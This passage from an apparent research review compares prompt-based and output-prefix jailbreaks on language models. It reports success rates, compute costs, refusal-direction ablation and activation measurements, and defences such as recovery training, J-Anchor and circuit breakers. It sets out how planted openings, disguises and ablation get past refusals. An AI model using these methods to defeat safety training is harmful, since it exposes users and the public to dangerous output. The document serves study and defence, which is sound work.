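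ReNeLLM and the optimised prefix together succeeded on 85.8% of requests on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their separate success rates were 63.7% and 12.2%, so at most 75.9% of requests could have succeeded with one attack alone. At least about a tenth of the requests therefore needed both attacks, unless extra tries or chance made up the difference. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the combination succeeded on 76.9% of requests, while the separate rates add up to 60.4%.

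We would expect this if an attack has to get past several obstacles in a row. The toy calculation can include separate filters by adding $c$, the chance that an exchange gets past them:

$$P(\text{harm}) = c \times a \times h.$$

A planted opening sets $a$ to 1, which achieves little if $c$ or $h$ is close to zero for a plainly harmful request. A disguise can raise $c$ and $h$ but still leave a fair chance that the model refuses in the first few words. Planting an opening after the disguised request removes that chance.

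The fixed-prefix results allow a rough estimate of $a$, and they are cleaner because a fixed prefix adds no search of its own. Adding the prefix to ReNeLLM raised the success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 37.7% to 72.7%. If the prefix did nothing except set $a$ to 1, then $a$ was about 0.52 under ReNeLLM alone, meaning that nearly half of the disguised requests that could have produced a harmful answer failed because the model opened with a refusal. The same calculation gives about 0.86 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both estimates are approximate because the prefix may also have changed $h$. The results also can't separate $c$ from $h$, because from outside, a filter that cuts off an answer looks much like a model that stops itself.

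Combined attacks also did better in tests on somewhat newer models. Kien Do, a developer at the security company Trend Micro, reported in April 2026 on 14 variants of the prefix attack, used to try to obtain malicious code or the operator's hidden system text. Most of the successes came from variants that set up an unrestricted persona and a made-up agreement earlier in the conversation, then planted an opening for the model's reply. GPT-4o resisted all the basic openings but sometimes complied when the prompt also disguised the request as a formatting task.

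Overall success rates were low, at 15.7% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 8.3% on Claude 4 Sonnet and 1.4% on GPT-4o. These rates count every attempt separately, so they would be higher if a request counted as broken once any variant worked. Every variant included a planted opening, so the test didn't measure how well the personas and disguises would have worked without one.

### The same words on either side of the header

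PAIR and the optimised prefix differ in both text and position. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Output Prefix Jailbreaks*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of position by moving the same text from one side of the assistant header to the other. They collected openings that the target model would use for harmless how-to questions, then inserted the harmful aim. The resulting text was short and readable, and stopped just before the instructions.

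They placed this text either at the end of the user's message or at the start of the response. In a third condition, the user's message asked the model to begin with an affirmative phrase such as "Sure, here's". The models were Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the requests came from AdvBench and from MaliciousInstruct, a set of 100 harmful questions.

The paper's main chart compares a 2% success rate for the attack at the end of the message with 69% for the attack at the start of the response, on Llama-3 and MaliciousInstruct. However, the 69% matches the paper's full results for a variant that also replaced the harmful question with a neutral instruction. The next table separates the two changes, using a trained classifier's scores for both prefix attacks.

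| Model and requests | Text at end of message | Opening only requested | Text at start of response | Same, with question removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MaliciousInstruct | 2% | 4% | 48% | 69% |
| Llama-3-8B, AdvBench | 1% | 3% | 52% | 58% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, MaliciousInstruct | 0% | 3% | 2% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, AdvBench | 1% | 4% | 2% | 38% |

On Llama-3, moving the text past the header still made a very large difference. Asking the model for an opening did almost nothing by comparison, although the two attacks also used different wording. On GPT-3.5, moving the text had no clear effect until the researchers also removed the question.

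Wang and colleagues attribute the GPT-3.5 result to a content filter that screened the harmful question. The filter may be part of the explanation, but removing the question also helped on Llama-3, which the researchers ran on their own hardware. A harmful question probably still makes refusal more likely after the model appears to have agreed, so removing it raises $h$ as well as $c$.

The low success rate on GPT-3.5 may have another explanation. If OpenAI's API ended the planted message and started a new one, the model received a made-up earlier reply and could begin its new reply with a refusal. By this report's definitions, that would be a prompt attack. Other researchers had much more success with planted openings on GPT-3.5. Jiang and colleagues measured a success rate of 51.0% with a fixed opening, and Li and colleagues measured 91.0%. The model versions, openings and judges differed,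 so none of these figures applies to GPT-3.5 in general.

Wang and colleagues also compared their prefix attack with the prompt searches GCG and AutoDAN. With the question left in place, the prefix attack succeeded on 48% of the MaliciousInstruct requests on Llama-3, compared with 6% for GCG and 8% for AutoDAN. The gap was much smaller on the older Llama-2-7B, where the prefix attack succeeded on 53% of requests, GCG on 36% and AutoDAN on 38%. Scoring by phrase matching instead of the classifier would have raised the prefix attack's figure on Llama-2 to 100% and made the gap look much larger than it was.

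### Searching for a better opening

In *Sockpuppetting*, Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026) compared simple output prefixes with GCG on 100 AdvBench requests. The prefixes were a standard affirmative opening, the same opening followed by a line break, and a version that looked like a title. At least one of the three worked on 22% of requests for Gemma-7B, 90% for Llama-3.1-8B and 99% for Qwen3-8B. GCG did little better than the request alone on Gemma and Llama.

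The prefix attack had three tries here and GCG had one, but each opening on its own also beat GCG on all three models. A bigger worry is that GCG performed unusually badly. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis used their own version, which stops early when the search stalls, and they warn that the gap is relative to this weak baseline. The gap is therefore poor evidence of how a prefix attack compares with a well-run suffix search.

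The researchers then combined the methods by running the GCG search inside the response. They searched for a string that, when placed after the assistant header, makes an affirmative sentence likely to follow. One version optimises ten tokens together. Another starts with a single token and adds one at a time, so each longer string builds on one that has already been optimised. They ran the search on 25 requests and tested the resulting string on 100 others. On Llama-3.1, the string built gradually succeeded on 71 of the 100, and the one optimised all at once succeeded on 3.

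The gradual version, which writes in the response, beat an ordinary GCG suffix by 64 percentage points on Llama-3.1. The two searches aimed for slightly different affirmative sentences, so writing in the response may not explain the whole gap. When Dotsinski and Eustratiadis ran a gradual search in the user's message with the same target sentence, it did as well or nearly as well on Gemma and Llama. Writing in the response kept a clear advantage only on Qwen.

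This seems to conflict with the experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which position had a large effect on Llama-3. The results probably differ because they moved ready-made text, which can serve as the model's opening only if it is in the response. A search can find text for either position that makes the same opening likely. Position would then matter most to an attacker who cannot run a search.

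On Llama and Qwen, the string built up gradually by search did worse than the best simple opening, which had the advantage of naming each request. On Gemma, the searched string did better, at 31% against 22%. Gemma often wrote the affirmative sentence and then refused anyway, so its resistance came mainly from a low $h$, and making agreement more likely could have only a limited effect.

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* showed that an ordinary GCG suffix in the user's message can also strengthen a planted opening. This result and the gains with ReNeLLM suggest that the best prompt for a combined attack changes what the model writes after it has agreed.

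### What each attack costs

A fixed prefix costs about as much as an ordinary response. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, did not test prefix attacks, but their formula for GCG shows how large the difference can be. For a model with $N$ parameters, they put the computation for one step of the search, leaving out the judge, at

$$C_{\text{step}} \approx (128 + 3)\cdot 2N L_{\text{opt}} + 2N L_{\text{gen}}.$$

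Here $L_{\text{opt}}$ is the length of the request and suffix in tokens, and $L_{\text{gen}}$ is the length of the response. The 128 is the number of candidate suffixes, and the 3 accounts for computing gradients. An attack with a fixed prefix needs only the compute in the last term. With a 100-token input and a 250-token response, both typical of their tests, the search in a single step takes as much compute as generating 52 responses. With the 512 candidates and 500 steps that Zou and colleagues used, the formula gives a total equivalent to generating about 100,000 responses.

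The difference in time is smaller, partly because a GPU can process existing text in parallel but generates new text one token at a time. For 100 requests on Llama-3-8B, Wang and colleagues needed 15.6 hours with GCG, 13.8 hours with AutoDAN and about six and a half minutes with their prefix attack. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis used about 64 hours on an A100, a data-centre GPU, to run GCG on individual requests, and about 7 hours for their whole experiment with simple openings, including the judging.

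These comparisons overstate the prefix attack's advantage if the attacker has many requests, because a suffix that works on all of them needs only one search. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis used about 16 A100-hours to find such suffixes for all three models. After that, each request requires generating only one response, the same as with a fixed prefix.

Handwritten prompts also take little computation. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi and colleagues measured the average computation per request needed for an attack to succeed on half of a set of HarmBench requests on Qwen2.5-7B. GCG took 400 trillion arithmetic operations, PAIR took 39 trillion, and randomly chosen templates, mostly of the kind Wei and colleagues had tested, took 23 trillion. The comparison between GCG and PAIR depends on the measure used. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) applies a penalty based on iterations rather than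 computation, and PAIR loses more of its score than GCG does.

| Attack | Preparation | Work for each request | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prefix | None | One response | Prefill or a local copy |
| Optimised prefix | None | Repeated responses, attacking model and judge | Prefill or a local copy |
| Handwritten prompt | A person's time | One response, or a few | User's message |
| PAIR | None | Repeated responses, attacking model and judge | User's message |
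| GCG, one suffix per request | None | A long search | Model's parameters |
| GCG, shared suffix | One long search | One response | Parameters for the search, user's message for the attack |
| Searched string in the response | One long search | One response | Parameters for the search, prefill or a local copy for the attack |

A fixed prefix is the obvious first choice for an attacker with a local copy of a model, since it takes almost no computation and often works. On a hosted service, access matters more than computation, because an attacker can't use a fixed prefix unless the service allows prefill. Even with prefill, the attacker may still need to put work into disguising the request well, as on Claude.

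### After a model update

A jailbreak that works today may fail on the next version of a model. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) tested several attacks in May 2026 and, after the researchers had disclosed their findings, tried them on OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol. Their own attack still worked sometimes, but much less often than on the earlier models. The other attacks in the follow-up either failed or were blocked before the request reached the model.

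GCG suffixes are especially likely to fail on a different model because the search fits them to one model's parameters. In the test by Ehghaghi and colleagues, suffixes found on another model succeeded on only 15% of requests to Qwen3-8B within ten tries. An attacker can't easily repeat the search on a new hosted model because its parameters are secret.

A plain affirmative opening isn't tailored to a particular model, so an attacker can try it on a new version immediately. It can still stop working, as the contrast between Claude 3 Haiku and Claude Haiku 4.5 suggests. A provider can also end the attack by removing prefill, as Do reports Anthropic did with Claude 4.6. But any attack that works on a downloaded copy of an open-weight model will keep working, because the developer can't update that copy.

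## Measurements inside the model during each attack

With an open-weight model, researchers can measure an attack's success rate and also read the model's activations, which are the lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token.

### Finding and changing the refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that a chat model's refusals depend heavily on one pattern in these numbers. To find it, a researcher picks a layer and a token position, averages the activations there over many harmful requests, and subtracts the average over harmless requests. If $\mathbf{u}(x)$ is the activation for request $x$, the refusal direction is

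$$\mathbf{r} = \operatorname*{mean}_{x\ \text{harmful}} \mathbf{u}(x) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{x\ \text{harmless}} \mathbf{u}(x).$$

Anything the two groups share, such as being written in English, mostly cancels out. The researcher repeats the calculation for other layers and positions and keeps the direction that affects refusal most.

Adding $\mathbf{r}$ to the activations of a harmless request should make the model refuse it. Removing $\mathbf{r}$ from the activations of a harmful request should stop the model refusing. To remove it, the researcher subtracts only the part of the activation that lies along $\mathbf{r}$:

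$$\mathbf{u} - \frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{r}}{\lVert\mathbf{r}\rVert^2}\,\mathbf{r}.$$

In a model with only two numbers per token, if harmful requests average (5, 2) and harmless ones (1, 2), then $\mathbf{r}$ is (4, 0). Adding $\mathbf{r}$ to a harmless request's (1, 3) gives (5, 3), and removing the component along $\mathbf{r}$ from a harmful request's (6, 3) gives (0, 3). The second number, which might encode the topic, doesn't change.

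Arditi and colleagues found both effects in real models. When Coalson and Hong removed the direction at every layer and token, the share of plain harmful requests that got a harmful answer rose from 2.5% to 92.0% on Llama-3-8B and from 1.5% to 60.0% on Gemma-2-9B.

Refusal probably involves more than this one direction. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) compared requests that Qwen2.5-1.5B refused with requests it answered under the same weak planted opening. Given one refused and one answered request, the best single direction identified the refused one about 73% of the time, while a classifier using all the activations did so about 85% of the time. But removing one direction is often enough to disable refusal, so the additional directions provide little backup.

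### What prompt attacks do to the refusal signal

Coalson and Hong measured the similarity between the refusal direction and the model's activations under six prompt attacks: GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, persuasion, handwritten jailbreaks and FlipAttack, which reverses the order of the words in a request and tells the model to restore it. They averaged cosine similarity across layers, where 1 means two lists of numbers point the same way and 0 means they are unrelated. All six attacks lowered the similarity in most cases, by up to 83% compared with the plain requests.

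The drop in the refusal signal is large, but it doesn't always lead to a harmful answer. Persuasion also weakened the signal, yet succeeded on at most 7.5% of requests on any of the five models in the main tests. A persuasive rewrite may ask for something milder, in which case a weaker refusal signal is appropriate and the answer is harmless. An average over all rewritten requests can't separate these cases from real jailbreaks.

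An intervention on a version of Gemma-2-9B with recovery training gives stronger evidence. FlipAttack reduced the model's refusal signal by 96.4% and succeeded on 82% of requests. Restoring the refusal direction while the model wrote its response cut the success rate to 0%, but adding a random vector of the same size left it at 80%, so general disruption can't explain the result. The test still doesn't prove that FlipAttack worked by weakening refusal. Adding this direction also makes models refuse harmless requests, so it might have stopped the attack whatever the cause.

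### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

A model could stop refusing because it no longer represents the request as harmful, or because it still does but complies anyway. Researchers need to measure harmfulness and refusal separately to tell which has happened.

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a method that Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025 to find a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction in the model's activations. Each direction is the difference between two average activations. The harmfulness direction is computed at the last token of the user's request, and the refusal direction at the formatting tokens that follow it, just before the response. On Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions are similar in the middle layers and nearly unrelated in the late ones.

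They then measured both signals before the response began, using three kinds of successful jailbreak: a role-play persona, PAIR, and CodeAttack, which presents the request as a code-completion task. The table shows the pattern at a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Request | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmless | Low | Low |
| Plain harmful | High | High |
| Persona | High | Low |
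| PAIR | Below harmless requests | High |
| CodeAttack | Low | Low |

Only the persona attack fits the idea that the model represents the harm but has lost its refusal signal. CodeAttack made a harmful request look harmless on both measures. PAIR is the most puzzling because Llama gave harmful answers despite a strong refusal signal, which shouldn't happen if this signal alone decides whether the model refuses.

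Chua and colleagues' PAIR result also seems to contradict Coalson and Hong's finding that PAIR weakened refusal. Both results could be correct, because Coalson and Hong averaged over all layers and included failed attacks, while Chua and colleagues chose successful attacks and focused on one late layer. The pattern was less clear on Qwen2.5-7B, where both measures stayed moderate to high under the persona and PAIR attacks.

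Older evidence is similarly mixed. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) reports that successful jailbreaks lowered the harmfulness signal at the end of the request in most of the models studied. One role-play attack on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lowered the signal much less but still succeeded 96.9% of the time.

Low similarity between the two directions doesn't show that refusal is independent of harmfulness. Kwon first took it as evidence that refusal relies on a different feature from harm, then withdrew the claim. Much of the apparent separation came from XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 59% of these, although its average harmfulness score for them was 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. Harmful requests without alarming words scored as high as other harmful requests, and the model refused all of them. Refusal mostly follows harmfulness,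 and alarming wording has a smaller influence.

Chua and colleagues also measured the signals during the response. Under the persona and PAIR attacks, both signals were strong while the model was writing harmful text, much as they were in other harmful responses. They concluded that the model detects the harm too late to change its response. But they took each attack's reading at the token where its signal peaked, which favours high readings. CodeAttack gave weaker readings than the other two attacks even at its peak.

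### What a planted opening leaves unchanged

A prefix attack can't weaken either signal before the response starts. In the models discussed here, each token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones, so adding words after the assistant header doesn't change any activation up to and including the header. Kwon points out that this follows from how the models are built and isn't an experimental finding.

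Kwon trained a probe on Qwen2.5-1.5B to separate harmful from harmless requests using the activations just before the response. Planting a short opening in the model's response cut refusals from 100% to 3%. The probe gave the requests that the model then answered an average harmfulness score of 0.975, compared with 0.055 for harmless requests, so the model was clearly not mistaking them for harmless ones before the response began.

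Harmfulness still had some influence when the attack was weaker. With a noncommittal opening, the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and was somewhat more likely to refuse those with higher harmfulness scores.

### How the refusal signal fades

Yang and colleagues followed harmfulness and refusal one token at a time, from the header through the planted opening and into the model's own text. They built their measurements from words instead of from examples of harmful and harmless requests:

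1. They listed words associated with refusal, such as "sorry" and "cannot", and words associated with harm, such as "illegal" and "dangerous".
2. They worked out which directions in a middle layer make each word more likely in the output. For this they used the Jacobian lens, a tool that Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026. It estimates, from ordinary text, how a small change to a token's activation in one layer affects the final layer at that token and later ones.
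3. They combined the overlapping directions into a few main axes for refusal and one for harmfulness.
4. At each token, they measured how closely the activation pointed along each axis.
5. They compared this value, $c$, with values from 500 harmless requests and their answers:

$$z = \frac{c - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the values for harmless text. A score of 0 equals that mean, and a score of 2 is two standard deviations above it.

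The next table gives average scores from 572 attacks on Llama-3.1-8B with the same short affirmative opening, of which 383 succeeded.

| Signal and outcome | First planted token | Last planted token | Model's own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, attack succeeded | 1.57 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| Refusal, attack failed | 2.16 | 1.66 | 1.58 |
| Harmfulness, attack succeeded | 1.55 | 1.30 | 1.15 |
| Harmfulness, attack failed | 1.56 | 1.57 | 1.80 |

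In successful attacks, refusal fell by more than half over the planted text, while harmfulness fell only slightly. Yang and colleagues describe refusal as reaching the harmless baseline by the end of the planted text. With this short opening, however, refusal was still 0.72 above the baseline when the planted text ended, and it came close to it only after the model began generating its own text. Harmfulness stayed above the baseline on average, but it varied enough between requests that some must have looked harmless.

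The claim that refusal fades faster than harmfulness depends on measuring from the first planted token. Harmfulness had already dropped by then, from 3.80 at the header to 1.55 in successful attacks. Between the header and the last planted token of failed attacks, refusal fell by 1.89 and harmfulness by 1.81, nearly the same amount. Drops measured from the header are hard to interpret, however, because the header and the response have different harmless baselines.

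Some of the fading may also come from the words at the measured position, not only from a weaker inclination to refuse. Kwon tracked a related measure, the strength of the harmfulness direction at the start of the response. It was 2.80 without an attack and 0.22 after an affirmative opening, but it fell further, to −0.82, after an innocent opening about a fun fact. Yang and colleagues partly allow for this by comparing planted tokens with harmless responses. However, their refusal axes come from words like "sorry", so a low score while a model is answering partly just means that the model isn't about to refuse.

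### Making the model reassess its response

Interventions can test whether the signals matter. The simplest, from *Any-Depth Alignment*, adds text rather than altering activations. At regular intervals, the software copies the conversation, adds the assistant header to the end of the unfinished response, and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software stops the response. Otherwise, it discards the copy and the original response continues.

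Gemma-2-9B refused only 0.4% of AdvBench requests when its response was prefilled with 500 tokens of a harmful answer. Re-inserting the header after those tokens raised the refusal rate to 90.8%. Claude Sonnet 4, a hosted model from 2025, refused less than 25% of requests after 100 prefilled tokens. Re-inserting the header raised its refusal rate to more than 95%, even after 500 prefilled tokens.

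The header makes the model start a new message, which is where refusal training has the most effect. The harmful text is still in the conversation, so its presence alone does not prevent refusal. Whether the model is in the middle of an answer seems to matter more, as the shallow-alignment account predicts.

A faster version reads the activations at the inserted header and uses a simple classifier to decide whether to stop. It raised Gemma's refusal rate to 100%. In tests on many model families, such classifiers were more than 99.5% accurate at the header and noticeably less accurate at the last token of the response. Information about harm was therefore available late in a response, but it was easier to extract after the header was inserted again.

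### Raising the refusal signal directly

J-Anchor, the defence that Yang and colleagues built from their measurements, changes the activations themselves. It reads refusal and harmfulness at the header, before the planted text can affect them, and intervenes only if the readings suggest a harmful request. It then sets a target for each refusal axis:

$$z^{\star} = \rho \times \max(z_{\text{refusal}},\, z_{\text{harmfulness}}),$$

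where both scores come from the header and $\rho$ is 2 or 3, depending on the model. Whenever refusal falls too low in the planted text or the model's own writing, J-Anchor adds enough of the refusal axes to push it back towards the target.

On AdvBench, J-Anchor cut the success rate of the short prefix on Llama-3.1-8B from 65% to 0%, and that of a 500-token prefix from 88% to 0%. As a control, Yang and colleagues made the same kind of correction along random directions, using StrongREJECT requests.

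| Model | Short prefix: no defence | Random directions | J-Anchor | 500 tokens: no defence | Random directions | J-Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.2% | 49.5% | 1.0% | 90.4% | 80.5% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 82.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 92.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 77.3% | 45.4% | 0.3% | 91.7% | 59.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.7% | 34.5% | 3.8% | 90.7% | 53.0% | 11.5% |

The choice of direction clearly mattered on three of the models, but on Gemma 4 random directions worked almost as well as J-Anchor, so we can conclude little from that result about refusal in particular. Kwon found something similar on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Replacing the activation at the start of the response with the average for harmful requests restored refusal every time, but so did using the average for harmless requests. Disrupting the planted text's influence can be enough to make a model refuse again.

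J-Anchor also does more than restore the refusal that the attack removed. With $\rho$ at 3, a header score of 3.5 gives a target of 10.5, far above any average in the Llama measurements. When Yang and colleagues left harmfulness out of the target and multiplied only the refusal score, 44.4% of the 500-token attacks on Llama still succeeded. The results show that a strong push towards refusal, guided by how harmful the request looked, can stop a prefix attack, but not that restoring refusal to its original level would be enough.

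A useful defence must also avoid over-refusal. J-Anchor left the refusal rate on XSTest at 7.6% for Llama and raised it from 12.0% to 16.0% for Gemma 4. Adding a fixed amount of the ordinary refusal direction on Llama instead raised over-refusal to 60.8%, and 56% of the short AdvBench attacks still succeeded.

The over-refusal figures depend heavily on the judge, especially for Any-Depth Alignment. In the original tests on Gemma-2-9B, the method's classifier wrongly flagged only 0.4% of XSTest requests. When Yang and colleagues tried the classifier version on Gemma 4, one judge put over-refusal at 60.4% and another at 12.8%. For J-Anchor on the same model, the two judges gave 16.0% and 15.6%.

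### Suppressed refusal or ordinary continuation

J-Anchor's success could mean either that planted words actively suppress refusal or that they just make it natural to continue answering. Kwon tested this by cutting the attention from the first tokens the model generates to the planted opening. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, this raised refusals from 3% to 24%. When the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt was cut instead, refusals were at 1%.

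In the base version of the model, which has no refusal training to suppress, the same cut reduced the share of responses with harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. This is good evidence that much of a prefix attack's effect comes from ordinary text continuation, as Lyu and colleagues argued from token probabilities. Direct attention is only part of the mechanism, though, since most attacks on the chat model still worked after the cut.

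Kwon had more success transferring the model's own state from a refusal, by averaging the activations early in normal refusals, subtracting the corresponding average for attacked responses, and adding the difference during new attacks. This raised refusals from about 0% to 74% on requests not used to calculate the difference, while a random vector of the same size left them at 0%. Refusals of harmless requests with the same planted opening rose only from 12% to 18%. Adding the difference during just the first half of an 18-token stretch worked about as well as adding it throughout, so the outcome seems to be decided early in the response.

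### Before and after the response begins

These results suggest that prompt attacks weaken refusal before the response starts and prefix attacks weaken it afterwards. In the toy calculation, a measurement at the header should mostly track $a$, the chance that the model opens with something other than a refusal. Later measurements, taken during the response, should give more information about $h$, the chance that harm follows.

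The claim about prefix attacks is better supported, partly because a prefix can't change the activations at earlier tokens. The intervention results also show that changing activations after the header can restore refusal. It is still unclear how much of the measured fading causes compliance and how much only accompanies it.

The claim is reasonably accurate for prompt attacks on average, but it is unreliable for individual ones. The persona attack fits it well, but CodeAttack also weakens the harmfulness signal, and PAIR can succeed on Llama while the refusal signal is still strong. A prompt attack can also continue to affect the model while it generates its response.

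Yang and colleagues came closest to measuring both attacks with the same method. They tested J-Anchor on Qwen3.5-4B against GCG, PAIR and TAP, a method related to PAIR, using prompts written to defeat the undefended model. The header reading was still high enough to activate the defence for 99% of GCG prompts, 97% of TAP prompts and 89% of PAIR prompts. J-Anchor uses the higher of its two warning signals, so most of these attacks had left at least one signal in place, but the activation rates don't show whether refusal itself had weakened.

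Pushing refusal back up also helped against these attacks. When they were used without a planted opening, it reduced GCG's success rate from 32% to 1%, TAP's from 32% to 4% and PAIR's from 58% to 21%. In a test that combined Crescendo conversations with a 500-token prefix, the defence activated in 84 of 100 conversations. Only one of those 84 ended in a harmful response, compared with 13 of the 16 in which it never activated.

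The classifier from *Any-Depth Alignment* allows a comparison of the two kinds of attack, but only on harmfulness. It reduced the average success rate of four prompt attacks on Gemma-2-9B from over 50% to 2%, so harm was usually detectable once the model began answering, whether the attack was in the prompt or the output prefix. None of these studies reports separate refusal and harmfulness scores for each token under both kinds of attack on the same requests, but Yang and colleagues' method could produce them with little modification.

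The models are also small. Kwon's main experiments used models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and Yang and colleagues used models with about 4 to 8 billion. Chua and colleagues extended some of their work to models with about 70 billion. Yang and colleagues turned reasoning off in the Qwen models, and Coalson and Hong excluded reasoning models entirely. These measurements therefore provide little evidence about models that reason before answering.

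## Training tested against both attacks

If prompt attacks and prefix attacks exploit the same weakness, training a model to resist one should help it resist the other. Several groups have trained models to resist attacks and then run both kinds on them, which tests this idea more directly than attacking undefended models. But the attack success rates mean little without over-refusal rates, because a model that refuses almost everything will resist any attack.

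### Recovery training

Qi and colleagues designed recovery training to make alignment deeper. Each training example has a harmful request, the first words of a harmful answer and then an abrupt refusal. The text reads oddly, with a list of materials breaking off into "I cannot fulfill your request". For a harmful request $x$ with planted tokens $\hat{y}_{1:k}$ and refusal $y^{-}$, and a harmless request $x'$ with response $y'$, the training minimises

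$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log P_M(y^{-} \mid x, \hat{y}_{1:k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log P_M(y' \mid x')\big].$$

The first term covers only the refusal, so the model doesn't learn to write the harmful words that come before it. In half of the examples, $k$ is 0, which makes them ordinary refusals. In the rest, $k$ is between 1 and 100. The second term keeps answers to harmless requests close to what they were before this training, and has four times the weight of the first ($\alpha = 0.2$).

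Qi and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B's chat model this extra training with 256 harmful examples.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefix, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Altered sampling, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Altered sampling, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

In altered sampling, the attacker changes the settings that control how the software picks each token, such as how often it picks unlikely ones, and keeps trying until a response lacks the usual refusal. This requires no attack text. The training only slightly reduced the model's general usefulness. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares a model's answers with those of an older model, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

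The training also protected against GCG, but much less than the toy calculation predicts. A planted opening sets $a$ to 1, so the 40-token results give an $h$ of 0.57 before training and 0.045 after. If GCG depended on the same $h$, its success rate on HEx-PHI would have fallen from 36.5% to about 3%, but it fell only to 18.4%. The GCG suffix stays in context throughout the response, which probably keeps $h$ higher than it is for a plain request.

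### What the harmful openings add

More training on plain refusals might have produced some of these gains too. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide the missing control in *Beyond Surface Alignment*. They trained two versions of each of four open-weight models (Llama-3-8B, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B) on the same data. One version was trained only on plain refusals, while the other was also trained on refusals that followed 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer. The table averages the results over the four models.

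| Attack | Original chat model | Plain refusals | With recovery examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 57.6% | 62.1% | 1.0% |
| GCG | 46.5% | 55.5% | 28.0% |
| CodeAttack | 78.1% | 52.7% | 53.6% |

Training on plain refusals did not reduce the success of the prefix attack or GCG. Adding the harmful openings almost eliminated the prefix attack, halved GCG's success rate and made no difference to CodeAttack, which disguises requests as code completion. One would expect these results if recovery training changes how the model continues after a harmful opening. GCG relies on such an opening, but CodeAttack can make the request look harmless, in which case nothing triggers the recovery.

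The results behind the averages vary a lot. Training on recovery examples cut GCG's success rate from 40% to 2% on Gemma but only from 62% to 50% on Llama-3. On Llama-2, training on plain refusals alone cut CodeAttack's success rate from 49.0% to 0.4%.

Coalson and Hong tested recovery training against six prompt attacks and ran new GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR searches against each trained model. They also measured how many of 50 harmless XSTest requests each model answered.

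| Model | Prompt attacks, before | Prompt attacks, after | XSTest answered, before | XSTest answered, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 14.2% | 2.2% | 72% | 30% |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.9% | 2.2% | 98% | 26% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 40.9% | 2.6% | 98% | 40% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47.5% | 39.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 28.5% | 9.0% | 94% | 98% |

In the three models where recovery training worked best against prompt attacks, it also made them refuse most of the harmless requests. Some of the apparent transfer is therefore just a greater tendency to refuse. Qwen is the exception, since it answered nearly all the harmless requests and still resisted most of the attacks, although GCG succeeded 43% of the time.

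Over-refusal also depends on what else is in the training data. Xie and colleagues included 500 examples meant to limit it. Their Llama-3 model refused 20.0% of borderline harmless requests after training on recovery examples, compared with 39.5% after training on plain refusals.

*Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) adapts recovery training to models that reason before answering. During reinforcement learning, half of the safety prompts come with up to 500 words of planted, flawed reasoning, which supports complying with harmful requests and is overcautious about harmless ones. The model therefore practises recovering from both mistakes.

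Planted text may not be necessary for this training. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes using only plain harmful requests to train a model to reason about safety. This made a prefix attack and two prompt attacks less successful, although all three still worked often, and it helped less against a broader collection of jailbreak prompts. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) reports that teaching models to adopt a safe role made most of those tested less vulnerable to prefixes than ordinary fine-tuning did, and caused less over-refusal.

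Some tests described as prefilling are prompt attacks. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) reports that a "prefilling" attack reduced its model's average safety by only 3.68%, but the attack added text to the end of the user's message, so the model still wrote the first word of its response.

### Circuit breakers

In 2024, two methods tried to avoid training on particular attacks by working on the model's activations instead. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, feed the same harmful answer to the original model and to a copy in training. If $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{u}'$ are the activations of the original and the copy, the copy is penalised by

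$$\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{u}'}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{u}'\rVert}\right),$$

which pushes its activations on harmful text away from the original's until the two are unrelated. A second penalty keeps the activations the same on harmless conversations. For Llama-3, they removed the harmful request from these examples and left only the answer, so that the training would bypass the model's existing refusals. The copy therefore learns to break down whenever a harmful answer is under way, however it started.

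They compared the result with R2D2, an earlier method that trains a model against GCG suffixes.

| Attack | Mistral-7B chat | R2D2 (Mistral) | Circuit breakers (Mistral) | Llama-3-8B chat | Circuit breakers (Llama-3) |
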